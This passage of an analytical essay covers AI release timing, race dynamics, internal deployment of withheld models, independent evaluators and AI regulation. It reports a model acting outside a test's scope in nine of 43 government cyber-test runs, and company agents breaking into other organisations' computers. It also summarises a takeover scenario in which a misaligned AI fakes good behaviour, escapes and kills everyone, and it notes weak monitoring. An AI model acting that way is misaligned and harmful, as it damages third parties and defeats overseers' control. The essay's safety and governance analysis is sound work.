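CSET's argument is a fairly good explanation of why outsiders might trust Anthropic more, although they couldn't see how close Claude was to being ready. But Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude did very little to slow the race, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT anyway. Some observers suspect that people at OpenAI had heard about Claude and built ChatGPT partly in response. If this speculation is true, Claude helped start the kind of race that Anthropic had withheld it to avoid.

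### If OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT

Google CEO Sundar Pichai said in October 2025 that Google would probably have launched a chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" if OpenAI hadn't gone first (NDTV, *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*). He has an interest in denying that ChatGPT caught Google unprepared. But Google certainly had an internal chatbot by then, because one of its engineers had already become famous for claiming it was sentient. Anthropic had one too, so some company would very likely have released something like ChatGPT during 2023 even if OpenAI hadn't.

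The launch therefore seems to have brought forward competition between chatbots by months rather than years, though those months may have been useful. Pichai also said that Google's chatbot still had many problems in late 2022 and that releasing it then would have been very risky. Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) reports a similar explanation, that the technology wasn't reliable enough. If he is right, ChatGPT pushed Google to release a product it would otherwise have spent more time fixing.

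Launching an existing model sooner, on its own, mainly reduces the time for testing. It also lets the public see sooner what companies have built, and it doesn't make the model more capable. Faster research is more worrying. Pichai described how, after ChatGPT's release, Google started work on its Gemini models and merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. Google might have done both eventually, but these changes could have sped up its research for years.

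### Spending and progress after 2022

If ChatGPT sped up AI development, companies should be spending more on data centres. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* tracks capital spending (on buildings and equipment) by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. This spending has grown by 70% a year since March 2023 and reached nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025.

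Earlier figures are harder to find. Voronoi, a site that publishes charts, puts spending by the same companies, excluding Oracle, at $23.8 billion in 2015 and $94.2 billion in 2020, which is growth of 32% a year. Extending Epoch AI's figures backwards at 70% a year gives roughly $155 billion in 2023, which would mean growth of only about 18% a year from 2020 to 2023. These rates are rough because the sources count different companies and may define spending differently, but those differences can't explain all of the increase from 18% to 70%.

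General growth in business investment doesn't explain it either. S&P Global (2026) reports that the five companies' share of capital spending by S&P 500 firms rose from 13% in 2020 to 30% in 2025, and analysts expect it to reach 52% by 2028. John Dinsdale, an analyst at Synergy Research Group, told CIO Dive that data centre growth had been particularly strong since ChatGPT's launch.

The break in spending came at about the right time for ChatGPT to have caused it, but how much of it ChatGPT caused depends on what would have happened otherwise. If a Google chatbot would have set off the same boom six months later, spending would have grown at 18% a year instead of 70% for those six months. From then on, spending would be about 20% higher because of ChatGPT (√(1.70/1.18) ≈ 1.20). That is a large sum, but far less than the fourfold rise since GPT-4's release. If no other launch would have excited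 investors as much, ChatGPT's share of the rise would be much larger.

Measures of AI's abilities show less of a break. By METR's measure, OpenAI's models improved only slightly faster after GPT-4. The extra money may still have had an effect, since new data centres take time to build, and progress might have slowed without it because developers had been relying on ever larger training runs. Epoch AI's index grew faster from 2024, which would fit a delayed effect, but the faster growth may have come from reasoning models, which developers might have built without ChatGPT.

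In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. The change would be a sign of acceleration if the researchers thought that AI was speeding up, but not if they had only realised that it was already further along than they had believed.

### Christiano's estimate

Even if a release speeds up AI, the harm may be smaller than it looks. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, argued this in 2023 about the narrower question of whether his colleagues should publish what they learned from testing AI agents. He accepted that publishing might attract more investment in AI. But developers who underestimate their own models take too few precautions, and he expected governments to respond mainly to evidence of what AI can do. He thought realistic improvements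 in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

Christiano also thought that speeding up AI development now partly slows it later. If AI companies buy all the available chips this year, they can train larger models next year, but further increases have to wait until manufacturers make more chips. Similarly, if researchers find the easy improvements now, fewer will be left to find later. In a related argument, OpenAI suggested in 2023 that building AGI sooner could make the final transition slower, because there would be less spare computing power for a sudden jump.

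Christiano guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day now, by improving AI agents, would slow later progress by about half a day, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that a day when AI is very powerful is worth about twice as much as a day now, because many more people should be working on the dangers by then, and they will be able to study systems much more like the ones that worry them.

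If speeding up by one day returns a fraction *f* of a day later, and a later day is worth *v* times as much as a day now, then speeding up loses one day now and gains the equivalent of *f* × *v* days. It breaks even when *f* × *v* = 1.

| Fraction of a day returned (*f*) | Value of a later day needed to break even (1/*f*) | Net effect if a later day is worth two (2*f* − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No value is high enough | −1.0 |
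| 0.1 | 10 | −0.8 |
| 0.25 | 4 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | +0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | +0.8 |

Christiano's two guesses imply that the benefit and harm of acceleration are exactly equal, which fits his description of himself as ambivalent. The result is very sensitive to both guesses. If only a quarter of a day is regained later, each day of acceleration loses the equivalent of half a day, but if three quarters is regained, acceleration is clearly beneficial. Overall, he thought that speeding up AI in 2023 was probably harmful, but much less so than many people concerned about AI believed. He estimated that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration, and called this a wild guess.

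Christiano's estimate was about sharing evaluations and doesn't transfer easily to product launches. He expected little acceleration partly because the people building AI already know what it can do, so published tests mainly inform everyone else. This was partly true of ChatGPT. Google had a similar chatbot and can't have learned much about the technology from the launch, but it did learn that millions of people wanted to use one. A test report can't prove demand this way, and it doesn't bring in revenue to spend on the next model.

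The fraction returned may also be lower for a launch. Christiano expected it to be positive for better software and for investment in AI itself, but well below zero for more and better chips. A negative fraction means a day gained now brings later progress forward by more than a day. Much of the money after 2022 went into data centres. To the extent that AI companies only outbid other buyers for existing chips, some of the acceleration should be returned. If their orders led manufacturers to build extra factories, it may not be.

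Epoch AI gives some reason to expect a slowdown later. It points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing power faster than the world as a whole. Once the leading developers hold most of the world's AI chips, their computing power can grow only about as fast as total chip production. Spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up chip production much further would require dramatic changes to the economy.

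The benefits of a launch are probably smaller too. Published tests can cover deception, hacking and other abilities that ordinary users rarely see, while surveys and experiments provide little evidence that using chatbots makes people better judges of AI. If a launch produced half as much useful understanding as a set of published tests and five times as much acceleration, Christiano's ratio of 5 to 10 would fall to between 0.5 and 1, and the launch would at best break even. Those two numbers are invented, but reversing his conclusion doesn't require extreme assumptions.

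A launch can still make people pay attention to tests they would otherwise ignore, as GPT-4's release did for its system card. Publishing test results can also speed up AI development somewhat, for instance if developers compete for the highest score. One reader of Christiano's essay suggested publishing only the best result on each task, without naming the model. The public would still learn what AI can do, but no company could advertise its score.

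### When disclosure makes a race more dangerous

Acceleration is especially worrying if it leads developers to neglect safety. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses a mathematical model to study whether rivals take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. In the model, two states race to build a powerful technology. Each decides how much effort to put into safety, which slows its progress. The winner uses the technology, and the less effort it put into safety, the more likely it is to cause a disaster that harms both states.

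Much depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. If the two states' performance levels are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))),

where *m* is the decisiveness. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss, and when *m* is very large, the state that is even slightly ahead almost always wins.

For example, suppose two equally capable states both invest fully in safety. Winning safely is worth 1, a rival's safe victory is worth 0.1 and a disaster is worth 0, so each state expects 0.55. One state then cuts its safety effort enough to create a 20% chance of disaster if it wins. If *m* is 1, its chance of winning rises only from 50% to 55%, and its expected payoff falls to 0.48. If *m* is 6, its chance of winning rises to 77% and its expected payoff to 0.64, so it has a good reason to reduce safety.

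Learning about a rival can therefore lower or raise the danger. States compete less if they learn they are far apart, but may sacrifice safety for a small advantage if they learn they are close. The researchers found that making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only when the race is highly decisive. In their main illustration, which uses the same payoffs as this example, public capabilities become more dangerous at *m* = 6. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had earlier suggested that openness was generally more dangerous, but their model assumed that the more capable side always wins.

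The researchers cite Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in October 1957, as one example of openness intensifying a race. The United States had given its own satellite programme low priority, but it launched a satellite within four months of Sputnik. In the missile race of the same period, secrecy intensified the competition. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By the time Americans learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965, the United States had more than 1,000.

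Like Sputnik, ChatGPT was visible to rivals, and anyone at Google could try it and see how good it was. Such openness could be dangerous if a small lead can decide the AI race, but it is unclear whether one can. Rivals usually overtake the best public model within weeks, so a small lead doesn't win the whole market. But if the first company to build AI that can improve itself could leave everyone else behind, a small lead at that point might decide the race. Disclosure would then be riskier near that point than it was in 2022.

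The model leaves out other effects of a launch, such as proving demand and giving rivals outputs to copy. In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including theirs. An experiment also casts some doubt on the idea that players who know they are far behind will relax. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people who fell behind in a simplified race were more inclined to develop AI unsafely, although a high risk to themselves made them more careful.

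Withholding a model but warning the public about it can also speed up rivals. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that can publish proof of a danger it has found. The warning gives a competitor a reason to be careful, because the danger is real, but also a reason to hurry, because the laboratory is probably ahead. If the laboratory's only reward for warning is less danger, its warnings lower the overall risk of an accident, even when they make the competitor hurry. If it also gains something else, such as a subsidy, its warnings may not lower that risk. Favourable publicity, which critics accused Anthropic of seeking with Claude Mythos Preview, could have the same effect as a subsidy.

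Ding acknowledges that public records can't show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. But OpenAI can react to very little information. It says it began a concentrated effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

Secrecy can also make it harder for companies to slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that would both lose everything in a disaster. Under some conditions, each firm holds back because it expects the other to do the same. But if a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it is more tempted to stop holding back. Prompt releases could therefore help companies restrain one another, but so could sharing internal test results with each other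 or with an inspector.

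## Withholding a model that its developer goes on using

A developer that withholds a model from the public usually goes on using it. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, and the public waited another nine weeks for a comparable model. A withheld model can help its developer write code, run experiments and build the next model. Delaying its release may slow rivals, but it slows the developer's own research only if the developer also uses the model less.

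### The argument against delay

*Beware delaying public deployment* is a mid-2026 essay from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. It argues that a developer shouldn't delay releasing a model unless it also slows development and internal deployment. The essay's main concern is a takeover, either by an AI with goals that no human shares or by one acting for a small group of people.

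The essay starts from the claim that the most dangerous use of a model may be internal research, in which a developer uses each AI to build a stronger one. The AI that takes over may act only after its release, but it got its goals from the AI that built it. In AI 2027, a model called Agent-4 automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a successor, Agent-5, whose goals differ from what people intended. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. One of its descendants kills everyone in 2030, long after people have lost the chance to intervene. According to the essay, safety tests before release probably wouldn't help, because an AI this capable could fake good behaviour, outmanoeuvre the people deciding on its release, or escape.

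Anthropic partly agrees about where the danger is. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that misaligned models are less likely to cause a catastrophe when customers use them than when the company does. Internal use is also growing. A critic quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) complained that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks at the company. But in June METR (2026) judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, so the argument applies mostly to later models.

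The essay also claims that a wide gap between internal and public models leaves society unprepared. If only one company and a few officials see how fast AI is improving, everyone else will plan for weaker systems. Outside researchers will also lack strong models to study, and power will be more concentrated. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* raises the same worry about concentrated power in discussing the restrictions on Mythos.

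Giving the model to selected researchers, policymakers and companies would provide some of the benefits of a release, but the essay's guess is that it would miss most of them. This is the weakest step in the argument, because Project Glasswing, a limited release, alarmed governments within hours, and there is little evidence that ordinary users would have learned much about hacking or automated research from using Mythos.

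A public release lets many people test what a model can do, an advantage that a limited release can't easily match. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and accepted that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field. Opus 4.6 was public, so a great many people could have tried. The absence of such reports means very little if only the developer's employees can use a model.

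### Misuse, acceleration and delay as a first step

A public model might help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks. The essay rates the catastrophic risk from models like Mythos as quite low. It accepts that delaying stronger models would probably reduce misuse in the short term, but describes the effect over the next one to five years as unclear and the effect after that as likely harmful. Releases allow more people to work on defences. Future superintelligent systems may also invent the worst weapons, in which case particular defences built now would matter less than how well society had handled AI in general.

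A developer could instead always keep its public models well behind its internal ones, so that defenders stay ahead. According to the essay, this might be the best policy against misuse, but it would cost a lot of money and take discipline. If the developer ever gave up the policy, the public would suddenly get much more capable models.

The essay's author thought Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. That seems too confident. Nearly all the software flaws the model had found were still unfixed in April, and withholding it can give defenders a head start of a few months, which is the kind of benefit the author concedes.

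The essay calls the acceleration of AI research "plausibly the biggest downside" of releasing models. Its author guesses that the benefits are larger, and suggests safeguards to stop outsiders from using a model for frontier AI research. But those safeguards would also stop the public from finding out how good the model is at AI research, the ability the argument is about.

Delaying releases might also be a first step towards delaying internal use or development. The essay calls this "very possible" and says people who support delay for this reason should say so. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. They slowed it after their agents had broken into other organisations' computers, so this is little evidence that delayed releases lead to slower development.

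The author calls the recommendation tentative, says they could "easily" change their mind, and is "far from confident" that policies which delay releases do more harm than good. In a footnote, the author goes further and proposes that companies release models that are close to automating AI research before using them for that research. This would remove the gap, but rivals would get each model as soon as the developer's own researchers did.

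### How far behind the public was

The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between the best model a developer uses itself and the best one the public can use. It is easiest to measure as the time until the public gets a model as good as the internal one. According to the essay, the gap for Mythos has lasted four months so far.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Best Claude model open to the public |
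|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff begin using an early Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | Fable 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 after a US government order | Opus 4.8 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | Fable 5 |
| 15 July | Anthropic's staff have a slightly stronger model, Model 2 | Fable 5 |

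The delay was 15 weeks counting to Fable 5's first release, or 18 counting to its return. In cybersecurity the delay didn't end, because Opus 4.8 answered those requests in Fable 5's place. By mid-July, though, the overall gap was small, since Model 2 was only slightly better than Mythos 5 and was worse at some things.

The same delay matters more when AI is improving faster. If the length of task that models can complete (their time horizon) doubles every *D* months, a delay of *t* months makes the public model's horizon shorter than the internal model's by a factor of 2^(*t*/*D*). With a delay of fifteen weeks (about 3.5 months) and a doubling time of seven months, the internal model's horizon would be about 1.4 times as long as the public model's. If automated research cut the doubling time to two months, it would be 3.3 times as long.

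People can also misjudge what AI can do even when they are right about the models they know. In March, someone could have correctly observed that no public model had taken over the AI Security Institute's simulated company network. But it would probably have been wrong to conclude that no AI could, because Anthropic was already using the model that would soon do it in the institute's tests.

### System cards and government tests

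Anyone can read a system card, but the developer writes it and outsiders can check only parts of it. Even good testers may lack tasks hard enough to find a model's limits. Before Mythos 5 launched, METR ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on the model and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

System cards can tell the public about a developer's internal use of its models, if people notice. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), drew attention to a new 24-hour safety review that Anthropic had introduced as a step to complete before using models more widely as agents inside the company. IST called this an important detail that others had overlooked. Specialists evidently read these documents closely, but there is no good evidence that many other people do.

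Government institutes can run their own tests on a model the public can't use. Britain's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published a report on 4 August, and Anthropic then investigated the transcripts. Fable 5's users had the same underlying model but could hardly have discovered this.

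In this case the public could read what officials had found only because the institute chose to publish it. The voluntary US scheme from June lets officials see a model before the developer's trusted partners do. By then the developer's staff may have been using the model for months, and officials can learn a lot without the public learning anything.

### Outside review of risk reports

Anthropic's August report rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact parts of it, but did neither.

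The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public report would therefore have been too reassured about the monitoring, and could have found that out only from the review.

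METR soon got much better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the six evaluators publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

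METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that July's models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The public can therefore read METR's conclusions on the question that most concerns the AI Futures Project, but can't check much of the evidence behind them.

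Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR, had argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outside scientists could then form their own views and tell rigorous evaluators from lenient ones, and companies could copy one another's safety methods. Her argument is persuasive for evidence about safety but harder to apply to evidence about research speed, because a description detailed enough for outsiders to check may also show rivals how to catch up.

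External review can also expose things the company has missed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins by its models and found three. In August, while gathering more transcripts for METR, it realised that the search had missed some transcripts, and found a fourth break-in, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

This kind of evidence reaches officials. On 30 September, METR's president told a US Senate subcommittee about the agent incidents (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). No known poll has tested whether the public has heard of METR's findings.

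### Researchers' access and reports on internal models

Researchers can learn more from limited access than from a public release if the developer also pays for the computing. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can't necessarily use a model just because it is available. Anyone could download DeepSeek-V3, for example, but the recommended chips for running it cost at least $256,000. The paper also warns that filters added to a chatbot can distort people's impression of the underlying model. Researchers with direct access to the model could avoid that problem. However, the developer usually chooses these researchers, others can't repeat their experiments without the same access, and the public learns only what the researchers publish.

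Developers can also report on models they never intend to release. Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in its August report, a month after the date the report covered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' cooperation. Its assessment period included the day Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview.

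Some of this information reaches newspaper readers, but not always the most important part. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that most coverage of the August report led with the higher rating for misalignment. The Next Web thought the eleven months without bioweapon filters on those chats were more serious. Readers of the other stories could have learned about Anthropic's fears for future models without learning that a safeguard had already failed.

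### What the three laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act all put their most visible duties at the point of release.

| Law | Before release | For internal models |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Publish a report on catastrophic risks, tests and the role of outside evaluators | Publish a plan for managing risks from internal use, and regularly send the state summaries of risk assessments |
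| RAISE Act, New York (from 2027) | Much the same as California | Probably similar, since its final text closely follows California's |
| EU AI Act | Notify the European Commission, test the model, and assess and reduce serious risks | Few clear duties if the model is used purely internally |

The American duties in the table apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 calculations to train. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 calculations to train.

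*Beware delaying public deployment* lists all three laws as possible causes of delay but doesn't mention California's rules on internal use. Those rules partly address its concern, but they mostly inform officials. The summaries of internal risk go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and Californians can't obtain them through a public records request. SB 53 also requires a developer to follow its own published plan, but this achieves little if the plan is vague. The critic whom Mowshowitz quotes complained that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework" contains nothing binding on internal deployment. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility.

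The EU's rules are less clear. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and its preamble excludes models used only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others. A company could argue that a research model fits that description, but the Commission could reply that a model that writes the code for a commercial chatbot is essential to it.

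Some US officials wanted much stricter rules on release after Mythos. Lawfare reports that Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, called for developers to prove their models safe before release, as drug companies must with new medicines. But a drug company earns nothing from a medicine until regulators approve it, whereas an AI developer can use an unapproved model to build the next one. A licence that covered only release could therefore delay public access to new models for months while the developer's internal models kept improving.
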